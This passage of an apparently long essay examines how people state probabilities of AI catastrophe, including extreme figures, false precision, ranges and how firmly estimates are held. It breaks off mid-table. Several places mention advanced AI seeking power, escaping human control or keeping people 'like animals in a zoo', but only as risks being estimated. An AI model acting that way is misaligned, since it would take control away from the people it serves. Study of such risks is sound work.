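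Yampolskiy thinks that whenever he meets somebody whose p(doom) rests on reasons independent of his own, another nine should "logically" be added to his estimate. Independent arguments do help. Ord and colleagues recommend using them because the conclusion then loses its support only if all of them fail. If four independent proofs each have a 1% chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all four do is one in 100 million. But a new reason justifies a whole nine only if it would leave at most a one in ten chance of survival by itself. It would take about ten independent reasons that each support a 20% risk to add one nine. Arguments about AI are also rarely independent. Most of them assume that a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with ours, so a mistake about that would undermine them all at once.

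In September 2026 the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) asked Yampolskiy whether his odds had changed. He answered that the number "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence", and that the individual nines don't correspond to anything. He compared a controlled superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would give zero odds of building. This makes the figure conditional on somebody building superintelligence, so the asteroid no longer affects it.

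A probability very close to 100% has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Physicists rule out perpetual motion because of laws that have survived every test for well over a century. Arguments that nobody could control a superintelligence are recent and haven't been tested on one. Losing control of AI also wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, from June 2024, Yampolskiy says that AI might keep people safe and alive but powerless, "like animals in a zoo". That could count as doom on a broad definition, but it isn't the extinction for which people usually quote him.

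### Thorstad's one in five million

Thorstad gave his 0.00002% as a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, and Carlsmith published it in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (December 2021). Open Philanthropy asked reviewers only for "rough subjective probabilities" in its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, so nobody should read the figure as the result of a precise calculation. If there is a 1% chance that he is wrong and a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is about 0.05%, or 2,500 times his figure.

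Thorstad could fairly ask where the 5% comes from, and his own numbers suggest a somewhat lower figure. His two lowest estimates are 0.1% for safe AI being much harder to build and 0.5% for humanity permanently losing power. If both should be 50% and his other four numbers are right, the risk is 1.1%. Even a 1% chance that he is wrong in this way would raise his total about 500 times, to 0.01%.

If he might be wrong only about the first of those steps, a 1% chance of error raises his total just sixfold, because the 0.5% still limits it. A chain of steps can therefore protect a low figure against mistakes, as long as mistakes at different steps don't tend to occur together. Here they probably would, because someone who had underestimated how capable advanced AI will be would be likely to misjudge both how hard it is to make safe and how well people could recover from a failure.

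Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the worry about AI seeking power. If he is right, people who relied on those defences should lower their estimates. But a weak case for a claim is different from evidence against it, and a figure as low as 0.1% needs some reason to think that the problem won't arise or that developers can easily solve it.

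### Lottery tickets

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reviews "guffawed" at Thorstad's number and told people to practise calibration. Another replied that extreme credences aren't wrong in principle. When there are millions of distinct possibilities, most of them must get tiny probabilities, since the total can't exceed 100%. Ord and colleagues accept this too, and repeat Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run a lottery if people couldn't correctly predict probabilities below one in a million.

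The formula still allows a very small probability of winning a lottery. Suppose you hold one of ten million tickets and there is a 1% chance that you are wrong to think the draw is fair. If somebody has rigged it, you have no reason to think they rigged it for your ticket, so your chance of winning is still about one in ten million. An equally small probability of AI catastrophe is harder to defend, because catastrophe could be much more likely if you are wrong to think people can control superintelligence.

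Whether a figure is too extreme also depends on the deadline. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of catastrophe over ten years, spread evenly, puts the chance of it happening tomorrow at about 1 in 35,000. If they expect most of the danger to come from later systems, they can put it far lower.

A different reply is that any forecast corrected for the chance that its model is wrong has to be a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reasoning that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be if it were. Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully allow for its own flaws, since that would take a second argument about the first, which could have flaws of its own.

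They are right that nobody should adopt the corrected numbers, 99.5% and 0.05%, as best estimates, because the 1% behind both is only an illustration. But a critic can be confident that Yampolskiy's kind of argument fails more than twice in 100 million times without knowing exactly how often it fails.

The criticism also holds even if the critic has considerable doubts about the method. A critic who thought there was only a 10% chance that 0.05% was a better figure than Thorstad's would still get a weighted average of about 0.005%, which is 250 times Thorstad's figure.

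### Which figure is cautious

A low p(doom) can be a confident claim, though people often assume it is the cautious one because it sounds less alarming. One reader of Carlsmith's report objected that a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 means being 95% confident that there won't be one, which seemed like a lot. Carlsmith replied that it is cautious to focus on the higher estimates when deciding what to prepare for, but that his best guess shouldn't lean either way. A homeowner can similarly buy fire insurance without thinking a fire is likely.

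A claim that needs many separate things to be true, such as that AI will kill everyone in March 2031 with a virus made in Norway, deserves a low starting probability. A claim about what happens unless somebody prevents it, such as that an untended garden will fill with weeds, can start high. Much of the dispute between Yampolskiy and Thorstad is about which kind of claim AI catastrophe is. Yampolskiy thinks safety is the outcome that needs a lot to go right, because it requires software that never makes a serious mistake in a hundred years or more. Thorstad thinks catastrophe is the claim that needs many things to be true, because AI systems would have to seek power, get it and keep it.

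Two 2025 commentaries in *Philosophy of AI* discuss how a forecaster's starting assumption affects the estimate. According to *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, most debates assume that humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not. The survival-story method of the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for ways humanity could survive. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* warns that this can make the risk look too high, because it is easy to overlook a way of surviving. It argues that the three philosophers neglected one, a world with many different superhuman AI systems. Starting from survival can make the risk look too low, because a forecaster may overlook a way of dying. It seems best to try both and see how far apart the answers are.

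Defaulting to 50% isn't cautious either. Someone who gives 50% to any question they find very uncertain might give it to extinction this century by AI, by an engineered pandemic and by nuclear war. If those risks were independent, those estimates would imply a 12.5% chance that humanity survives all three.

### When the number alone is enough

A literal 0% or 100% is open to criticism whatever the argument behind it. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio you multiply them by, so someone who literally gives AI catastrophe a 0% chance couldn't rationally change their mind even while watching one happen. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Andreessen may just be rounding when he gives 0%.

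Yampolskiy's 99.999999%, if read as a probability, is almost as clearly unjustified, because it implies an error rate too low for anyone to support for an untested argument. This criticism doesn't make catastrophe unlikely, though. At 99.5% he would still have strong reason to want the permanent ban on superintelligence that he campaigns for. Correcting Thorstad's figure could matter more in practice. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a 0.00002% chance of it means 1,600 expected deaths, and a 0.05% chance means four million.

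Thorstad's 0.01% can't be dismissed on sight, since a person with several independent reasons for thinking catastrophe unlikely could reach it. At least a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters gave an even lower probability of extinction by AI by 2100. But a figure this low needs stronger evidence, and a critic can work out roughly how strong. The chance that the sceptic's reasoning is wrong, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case, must be no more than 0.01%. Two independent reasons would be enough if each were 99% likely to hold and could rule out catastrophe by itself. A single reason that is 99% likely to hold would be enough only if the sceptic could also show that catastrophe would be no more than 1% likely without it.

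## How many digits a number can support

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, published an essay putting his p(doom) at 2.76%. He had worked through a list of reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, which left a 30.63% chance that it would. He then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because most superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried either.

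False precision means stating finer distinctions than your judgement can make. By stating 2.76%, Robins implied that he could tell a 2.76% risk from a 2.8% one. Yet if he had picked 0.25 instead of 0.2 for the superforecasters, he would have got 3.4%. He also mistakenly applied the three factors to the probability, though he meant them as likelihood ratios, which multiply odds. Multiplying the odds gives 3.8%, so this mistake matters more than the last digit. Within eleven days of publishing, he had changed the figure to 3.38%, and on Shapira's podcast episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* he gave it as "around 3%".

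By August 2026, Robins put his P(doom) at 17.42%. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he calls his earlier method "completely wrong" and takes a weighted average instead. He gives 40% of the weight to his own estimate of 42.22% and 60% to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. He admits that the 60% is "largely arbitrary". A weight of 61% would have given 17.00%, so the decimals are meaningless. He also says he could have adjusted logarithmically. Averaging the log odds with the same weights gives about 5%, so even the first digit depends on a choice of averaging method that he can't justify.

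Some of the extra digits are harmless, because they let a reader check the sum and because rounding partway through a calculation adds error. Robins also says that he has wide error bars and wanted a headline number, but he could have kept the digits in the working and rounded the answer.

A figure can be extreme without being falsely precise. Thorstad's 0.00002% has only one significant digit, so false precision isn't grounds for criticizing it, though it may have other faults.

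A critic who calls a p(doom) too precise may mean that its last digits carry no information, that the evidence supports only a range, or that the forecaster is using the number to say "I don't know". Each of these complaints needs different evidence to support it.

### What rounding costs

Mark Lowenthal, who spent three decades in US intelligence, asked in a textbook what the difference was between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) addressed this question in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made these forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a wider category and measured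 how much its Brier score worsened. With three categories, for example, every forecast between 67% and 100% became 83.3%.

The table gives the median increase in error across the questions.

| Forecasters | Seven equal categories | Three | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
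| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding to seven equal categories made most people's forecasts only slightly less accurate. Superforecasters lost much more accuracy, partly because their errors were so small that any increase was large in percentage terms. The 2015 guidelines for US intelligence analysts also use seven categories, but the lowest covers probabilities only up to 5%, while the lowest of seven equal categories goes up to 14%. On the guidelines' scale, superforecasters' median loss was only 1.7%. Much of their skill apparently lay in distinguishing small probabilities from very small ones.

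The researchers also estimated how many equal categories each person could use before further rounding made no detectable difference. The average superforecaster could use about 11, each about nine percentage points wide. Someone of average skill who wasn't a superforecaster could use fewer than four. These estimates are cautious because a loss of accuracy from rounding is harder to detect in someone who has made few forecasts. Practice, teamwork and an hour's training in probability were all associated with finer distinctions, but education and skill with numbers made no difference once the researchers controlled for forecasting accuracy.

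Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* claims that when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. That may be true of superforecasters as a group, but for one person the evidence here supports only steps of about ten points. About three quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of five anyway.

Most of this doesn't carry over to p(doom). Forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the researchers could measure how much accuracy rounding lost only because they knew what had happened. The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. To use the logarithmic score, Friedman and colleagues had to change every forecast of 0% to 1%, so they couldn't test whether anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

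For forecasts below about 14%, where many p(doom) figures lie, the results depended on who was forecasting. Replacing all the superforecasters' low numbers with a single middle value raised their median error by 32%. Doing the same for forecasters as a whole slightly improved the median score, so ordinary forecasters' low numbers may have conveyed little more than "unlikely". Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That is encouraging for superforecasters, but they had learned on questions whose answers became known.

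### Defending a number against its neighbours

Without outcomes, a critic can still ask whether the forecaster could defend the number against one a few points away. If someone says 11% and could argue against 20% but not against 13% on the same evidence, they should say "about 10%". Below about 5%, it makes more sense to compare the number with its double and its half than to add and subtract points, because going from 1% to 4% quadruples the risk.

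The reasons for preferring one number to another have to be about AI, since anyone can defend 17.42% by pointing to the multiplication. Robins has a reason to reject 9%, the figure he would have reached by giving the superforecasters 80% of the weight, as he says he did last year. He trusts them less now because they badly underestimated AI progress. But he has no reason to reject 22%, the result of a 50% weight, since he writes that he could easily have chosen a higher or lower weight. "Somewhere between 10% and 25%" would be a fair report of his view, though his uncertainty about the method would lower the bottom of the range to 5%.

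Nobody could justify choosing 10.1% over 10%, so a forecast of 10.1% should be rounded. The extra digit doesn't make the forecast too high or too low. Rounding can also go too far. A forecaster who has good reasons for 2% rather than 8%, but reports only "under 10%", hides a fourfold difference.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think that on some questions even a rounded number is too precise. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives the example of a stranger who comes up to you in the street and takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. It seems absurd to say there is a 54% chance, or any other exact chance, that the next object will be toothpaste. An imprecise credence, which is a belief state represented by a range of probabilities such as 10% to 80%, can seem more reasonable.

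James M. Joyce, whose accuracy argument for coherence came up earlier, thinks a range is the right response to thin or ambiguous evidence, even for someone with unlimited time and brainpower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates his reasoning with two coins. You have seen the first land heads in about half of 100 tosses, and you know nothing about how the second is weighted. If you have to give each a single number, it is 50% for both, although you know far more about the first. With ranges, you can give 50% to the first and the whole range from 0% to 100% to the second. The entry compares a range to a committee whose members each have a precise set of probabilities compatible with the evidence.

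AI catastrophe seems closer to the bag than to the first coin. On Joyce's view, Shane Legg's range of 5% to 50% for human extinction may have been a better answer than any single number within it.

Elga, whose example it is, thinks that ranges are a mistake, because they give bad advice about what to do. He imagines somebody offering you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses you $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins you $15 if it isn't.
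- Bet B wins you $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses you $10 if it isn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Bet A is worth taking if the probability of toothpaste is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%, so nobody with a single probability would turn down both. But with a range of 10% to 80%, the average payoff could be anywhere from −$5 to $12.50 for bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for bet B. Neither bet is clearly good, so you may refuse the first and then the second, and miss a certain $5.

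A range of probabilities can also leave decisions about AI unsettled. Suppose a safety law is worth its cost if the risk is above 5%. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% may support or oppose the law, and their credences don't favor either choice.

Defenders of ranges have several replies. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who developed the idea of using ranges, accepts that refusing both bets can be rational. Another reply is to bet as if the probability were the middle of the range, 45%. Elga answers that if a range always leads to the same choices as 45%, there was little reason to object to 45%. A third reply is that you should take bet B if you have refused bet A. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has the same reasons to take bet B whether or not they were offered bet A. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise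 credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The third reply seems good enough for practical purposes, since people who know that both bets are coming can see that refusing both is worse than taking both.

Elga's argument is also about perfectly rational people. Someone who says "5% to 20%" because they can't pin down their own opinion isn't disagreeing with him. Most p(doom) ranges are probably given for this reason.

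The philosopher Roger White raised a different objection in 2010, that learning something can make a range wider. Suppose the stranger knows what is coming out of the bag next. He takes a fair coin, paints over both faces, and writes "toothpaste" on one and "not toothpaste" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads, so before he tosses it, your credence in heads is 50%. It lands with "toothpaste" showing. The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the next object is toothpaste, so your credence in heads has to match your credence in toothpaste, which is 10% to 80%. If it had landed with "not toothpaste" showing, your credence in heads would have become 20% to 90%. You could have known before the toss that your 50% would become a wide range whichever way the coin landed.

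Each committee member obeys the rule about foreseeable changes of mind, even though this looks like such a change. A member who gives toothpaste 30% moves to 30% for heads after one result and 70% after the other. The two results are equally likely, so the average is still 50%. Defenders can say that the toss has linked a question you understood to one you didn't, and that your new range for heads reflects this. That is reasonable, but it is odd that you would be better off not looking at the coin.

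Ranges are also hard to score for accuracy. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler 2016) shows that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for them. Under any accuracy measure, then, someone could hold a range and expect to score at least as well by reporting something else. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that Joyce can't keep both his accuracy argument and his ranges.

### Where the range should end

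A critic can reasonably ask for a range, but a forecaster who gives a single number and explains how little evidence supports it hasn't done anything wrong. If the evidence is too thin to support 10%, it is presumably too thin to support "5% to 20%" as well. A forecaster who gives that range has two numbers to defend instead of one, and has to explain, for example, why the lower end is 5% and not 4%. Elga mentions that the ends of the range may themselves be vague, which is probably true of most people's ranges but doesn't help anyone choose the ends.

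A range from 0% to 100% avoids the need to choose endpoints, but even years of watching AI systems misbehave would not change it. If your committee has a member at every value in between, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises each member's probability, but together they still cover everything from 0% to 100%.

The endpoints of some ranges can be justified. Suppose somebody gives a 60% chance that superintelligence exists by 2060 and a 50% chance that nobody knows how to control one by then, but has no idea how the two are related. The chance of both is at least 10%, because the two add up to 110%, and at most 50%. Multiplying them to get 30% would assume that they are independent. The range "10% to 50%" follows from what the person believes, and a critic could fairly object that "30%" implies more than the person knows.

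Someone who can say how plausible each value in a range is can reduce the range to a single number. Friedman and colleagues point out that, for most purposes, a probability equally likely to lie anywhere in a range is the same as the range's midpoint. If Legg had thought every value between 5% and 50% equally plausible, he could have said 27.5%, or preferably "about a quarter". Only someone who won't weight the values at all has a reason to insist on the range.

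### "Fifty-fifty"

Someone who gives a p(doom) of 50% may only mean that they have no idea. In the late 1990s the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin studied why people so often answer 50% when they write down probabilities in their own words or in a blank space. They traced the excess to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which many people use in that sense. People gave that answer less often when they saw a numbered scale from 0% to 100%.

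People who answer 50% because they have no opinion can distort a survey's average. If 90 people say 5% and ten of these people say 50%, the mean is 9.5%, nearly double what anybody with an opinion believes, while the median is still 5%.

Ignorance doesn't justify a 50% probability of AI catastrophe, because everybody knows something relevant, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. The Astral Codex Ten essay that makes this point does defend 50% as the right answer for someone who really knows nothing. That answer works for a coin, whose two sides you have no reason to treat differently. The essay takes a probability to describe the balance between outcomes, not the amount of information behind it. A philosopher who has spent a lifetime on whether God exists and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds can both say "I'm not sure", and anyone who wants to know how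 much thought went into the answer can ask.

The 50% also depends on how you divide the future into possibilities. With only two, doom and no doom, it seems reasonable to give each 50% if you have no evidence about either. If you split doom into extinction and permanent loss of control, there are three possibilities, and giving each a third makes doom 67%.

A critic can test whether someone's 50% is a real estimate by changing the question and seeing if the answer changes. A person who gives 50% to a catastrophe by 2100 should usually give less to one by 2035, and less to extinction than to catastrophe of any kind. If they answer 50% every time, the 50% means they don't know. Irving's 50% is conditional on superintelligence, so he should give a lower figure without that condition.

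Someone who fails this test hasn't estimated the risk, so their 50% isn't an overestimate. The critic should leave it out of any average and ask them what they do know.

### Words hide more

Calling AI catastrophe "a real possibility" instead of giving a number avoids all these faults, but readers may misjudge how likely the writer thinks it is. Friedman and colleagues give an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked his military chiefs about invading Cuba. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote this thought people would take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

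Slides by Tetlock list the ranges of probability that people take such phrases to mean. "A real possibility" ranges from 22% to 89%, "some chance" from 5% to 42%, and "it's a possibility" from 0.1% to 45%. The last range includes both the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% and Amodei's 25%, so they could all sign a statement that AI catastrophe is a possibility without revealing that their estimates differ by a factor of more than 60.

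The best argument for using words instead of numbers is that a number sounds as if somebody calculated it. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council explained that it avoided exact figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". That is a real drawback, and Robins's two decimal places make it worse. But a forecaster can round the number and say that it is a guess, as Hinton did with his 10% to 20%. A listener then learns roughly how worried he is and how little calculation went into the number, whereas from "a real possibility" the listener would learn only that he isn't completely sure either way.

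## How firmly a number is held

Someone who says "about 10%" hasn't said how easily that figure would change. Suppose Rosa and Tom both say 10%. Rosa is sure of a model of AI risk in which the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Tom thinks two models are equally likely to be right. In one, ordinary training makes AI fairly safe and the risk is 1%. In the other, AI systems tend to pick up goals of their own and the risk is 19%. His 10% is the average of the two.

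Then researchers publish a result that was nine times as probable under the 19% model as under the 1% model. Tom's even odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the 19% model, and his new figure is 0.9 × 19% + 0.1 × 1%, or 17.2%. Rosa had no doubt about her model, so she stays at 10%. If the result had favored the 1% model just as strongly, Tom would have dropped to 2.8%.

Rosa's 10% is more resilient than Tom's, meaning that it would move less in response to new evidence, but only if the evidence is about which model to believe. News that is three times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, whichever model is right, would move both of them from 10% to 25%. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about resilience in 1977.

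### Weight of evidence

In his 1921 book on probability, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished how far evidence favours a claim from how much evidence there is. He called the amount of evidence its weight. New evidence can add weight without changing the probability.

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that anyone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief faces a paradox, which he called the paradox of ideal evidence. You pick up an unfamiliar penny and give 50% to heads on the next toss. Then you watch a thousand tosses, exactly half of which land heads, and you still give 50%. If the 50% measures your ignorance, the thousand tosses seem to have taught you nothing.

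The tosses did change other credences. Suppose you began by thinking every possible bias equally likely. Your credence in getting ten heads in a row was one in eleven before the thousand tosses and is about one in a thousand after them. Ten heads in a row would raise your credence in heads on the next toss from 50% to 92% with the unfamiliar penny, but only to 50.5% with the tested one. James M. Joyce argued in 2005 that the weight of evidence tends to show up in how stable a credence is rather than in its value. Peden, in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, answers Popper differently, by measuring weight with a range of probabilities, which can narrow as evidence accumulates even if its midpoint stays the same.

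More evidence doesn't always make a credence more resilient. If Rosa learns that her model contains a serious mistake, she has more evidence than before, but her 10% estimate is much easier to change.

### Averaging out to one number

Tom has higher-order uncertainty, meaning he is unsure what probability his evidence supports. He might express it by saying "10%, but it could be anywhere from 1% to 19%". A common objection is that such error bars are meaningless, because if he thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, then his probability is 10% and he should just say so.

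In spring 2011, officials gave President Obama estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The estimates ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and he found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that anyone can condense such a range into a single, clearer estimate.

For a single decision that can't wait, the objection is right. Rosa and Tom should pay the same price for a bet on catastrophe, if anyone could collect on it. Suppose a safety programme would remove the whole risk at a cost of 12, on a scale where a catastrophe is a loss of 100. A 10% risk has an expected loss of 10, so neither of them should buy the programme today.

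Tom and Rosa should disagree about whether to pay for research before deciding. If Tom can run the experiment first, he has a 50% chance of ending up at 17.2%, in which case he would buy the programme and gain 5.2. Otherwise he ends up at 2.8% and doesn't buy it. The experiment is therefore worth 2.6 to him, and he should be willing to wait for the result if waiting costs less than that. It is worth nothing to Rosa, because no result would change what she does. The single number is enough to decide what to do today, but it leaves out this difference.

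Higher-order uncertainty means something when the person can say what they are uncertain about, such as which model is right or what they would think after a month's study. Otherwise, the objection is a strong one. If nothing could ever help you choose between a world where the probability is 1% and one where it is 99%, you might as well say 50%.

### Typical worlds and the average

An entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, used higher-order uncertainty to argue that most people worried about AI had overestimated the risk. Its author, a health economist, asked 42 readers of AI-risk forums to give a probability for each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

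About half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or more. The author concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single figure for catastrophe from out-of-control AI once somebody builds AGI. When the probabilities of several steps are multiplied together, one very low probability makes the total low, however high the others are. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

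The 1.6% was a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low results a lot of influence. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6%. One commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the results were above 35%. Those results alone add at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so on the essay's own figures the chance of catastrophe can't be 1.6%.

Another commenter explained the mistake with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but you don't know which. You win $80 if both land heads and lose $20 otherwise. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. A one-off choice depends on the ordinary average of these, 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 to you. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which would lead you to turn the bet down.

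The economist had borrowed the method from work on why we see no alien civilisations, where the average can mislead. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contains ten billion other civilisations or none, the average number would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. This problem doesn't arise when you are averaging probabilities, because their average is the probability you need.

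Drawing each step's probability from a different person also lowers the result. If one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99% to each, their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of only 2.6%, because it assumes that learning who is right about the first step gives no evidence about who is right about the second. The effect was smaller in the survey, where multiplying each respondent's own answers gave an average risk of 17.3%, compared with 9.6% from mixing them. The 1.6% result also depended on a few extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers for each step raised it to about 7%.

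The essay's recommendation to spend much more on learning whether AI is very dangerous is still sound for anyone in Tom's position, but it is no reason to halve a p(doom). The essay compared the situation to buying a house in a neighbourhood where one bad electrician did some of the wiring. Suppose he wired 18 of every 100 houses, and those have a 50% chance of catching fire each year, while the others have a 1% chance. Most houses are quite safe, but the average risk is about 10%, and an insurer who can't tell the houses apart has to charge for that average. The owner's best move is to find out who did the wiring.

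### Saying how firm a number is

Intelligence agencies ask analysts to attach a confidence level, such as "high" or "low", to their probabilities. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, think these levels mix three things. The first is how much the estimate rests on reliable evidence about the case rather than on the analyst's prior assumptions. The second is how widely reasonable people could disagree about the estimate. The third is how much the analyst expects it to change with further study, given the time and money available.

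Whether to act on a probability depends partly on how much more could be learned by waiting, and on what waiting would risk. In 2007 American analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria was a military nuclear reactor. President Bush didn't bomb it, partly because the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon and the analysts could go on studying it. The evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan was weaker. The head of the CIA's team put the chance at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. But by spring 2011, when President Obama ordered the raid, officials had run out of ways to learn more, and each week of waiting gave the people in the compound another chance to leave.

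Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials use these distinctions by giving 223 national security professionals three invented scenarios, including a hostage rescue, and randomly varying the stated probability and the three kinds of confidence. Each affected the answers. What analysts said about new information affected willingness to delay about twice as much as it affected any other judgement. In another experiment, 1,000 people recruited online made political forecasts and rated all three kinds of confidence. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and the differences varied consistently with the question. So people without training can report the three separately, though the experiment couldn't show whether their reports were accurate.

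A p(doom) usually rests on little direct evidence and leaves a lot of room for disagreement, but people can still hold it firmly. Eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed the sceptics' median. A critic who points out how little evidence supports such a figure hasn't shown that more study would change it.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests stating an estimate's resilience, meaning how much further research would be likely to change it. Its example is a 12% chance that the United Nations will declare a famine in South Sudan, with the note that another five hours of work would probably move the estimate by six percentage points. For p(doom), somebody might say "10%, and I'd expect a week's reading to move me by about four points". Other people can check the second part without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens. The forecaster can do the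 reading and see how far the number moves, and enough such tests would show whether they habitually overstate how firmly they hold their estimates.

The rules of probability limit how far a person can expect their estimate to move. On average, it can't move more than it would if they learned for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At 10%, learning the answer would mean a 10% chance of rising 90 points and a 90% chance of falling 10 points, for an average move of 18 points. For a current estimate p, the limit is 2p(1 − p). Someone who says "1%, but an hour's thought would move me by five points on average" is therefore claiming more than the limit of about two points allows. And because the expected rises and falls must cancel out, anyone who expects their figure either to double or to halve must think halving twice as likely.

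*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts report three numbers that add up to 1: the strength of the evidence for catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the amount they don't know. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against it is 2/6, and the unknown part is 3/6. A star is therefore 4/6 plausible, because only two sides definitely lack one.

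Lohn gets a probability by leaving out the unknown part and dividing the evidence for by the total evidence for and against. For the die that gives 1/3. A 25% chance of catastrophe, the median of the worried group in the adversarial collaboration before its discussions, could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Someone with the first set of numbers thinks they know everything relevant and that catastrophe is unlikely. Someone with the second has almost no evidence either way and thinks catastrophe is 99.7% plausible. If each found another 0.001 of evidence for catastrophe, the first would take it from the evidence against and stay at about 25%, while the second would take it from the unknown part and go to 40%.

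Lohn also shows that the worried group and the sceptics could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe and still give different probabilities. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], which gives 0.1%, and the worried group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives 25%. They would disagree only about the case for safety and about how much is unknown. These numbers are invented, and Lohn thinks the two groups probably did differ over the case for catastrophe.

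The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the proposal. It assumes that the unknown part would divide in the same proportions as the known part. For the die, it assumes that one of the three unseen sides has a star. For [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], it applies the split of the known 0.004 to the unknown 0.996. The result can be wrong, as it is in Tom's case. One natural way to write Tom's view is [0.01, 0.81, 0.18], since both his models give catastrophe at least a 1% chance and neither gives it more than 19%. Lohn's formula turns that into 1.2%, although Tom's probability is 10%.

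Combining experts' estimates is also awkward. If one expert gives 15% and another 20%, and neither admits to any ignorance, one standard rule that Lohn describes gives a combined risk of 4.2%, because it treats the two estimates as independent and each as strong evidence against catastrophe. AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, and for that situation Lohn recommends a kind of averaging, which gives about 17%. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give different results and that experts may be no better at estimating the strength of evidence than at estimating probabilities. The brief's most useful advice is to ask everyone who gives a p(doom) how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, and then how strong the evidence against it is.

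### An evening at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard event on existential risk answered the same questions before and after it, which gives a rough measure of how easily such numbers change. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It*, a physicist questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, compares the answers of the 89 people who completed both surveys. They chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their answers, six lowered theirs and 54 kept the same one.

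How far people moved depended on how much they already knew about the arguments.

| Earlier familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
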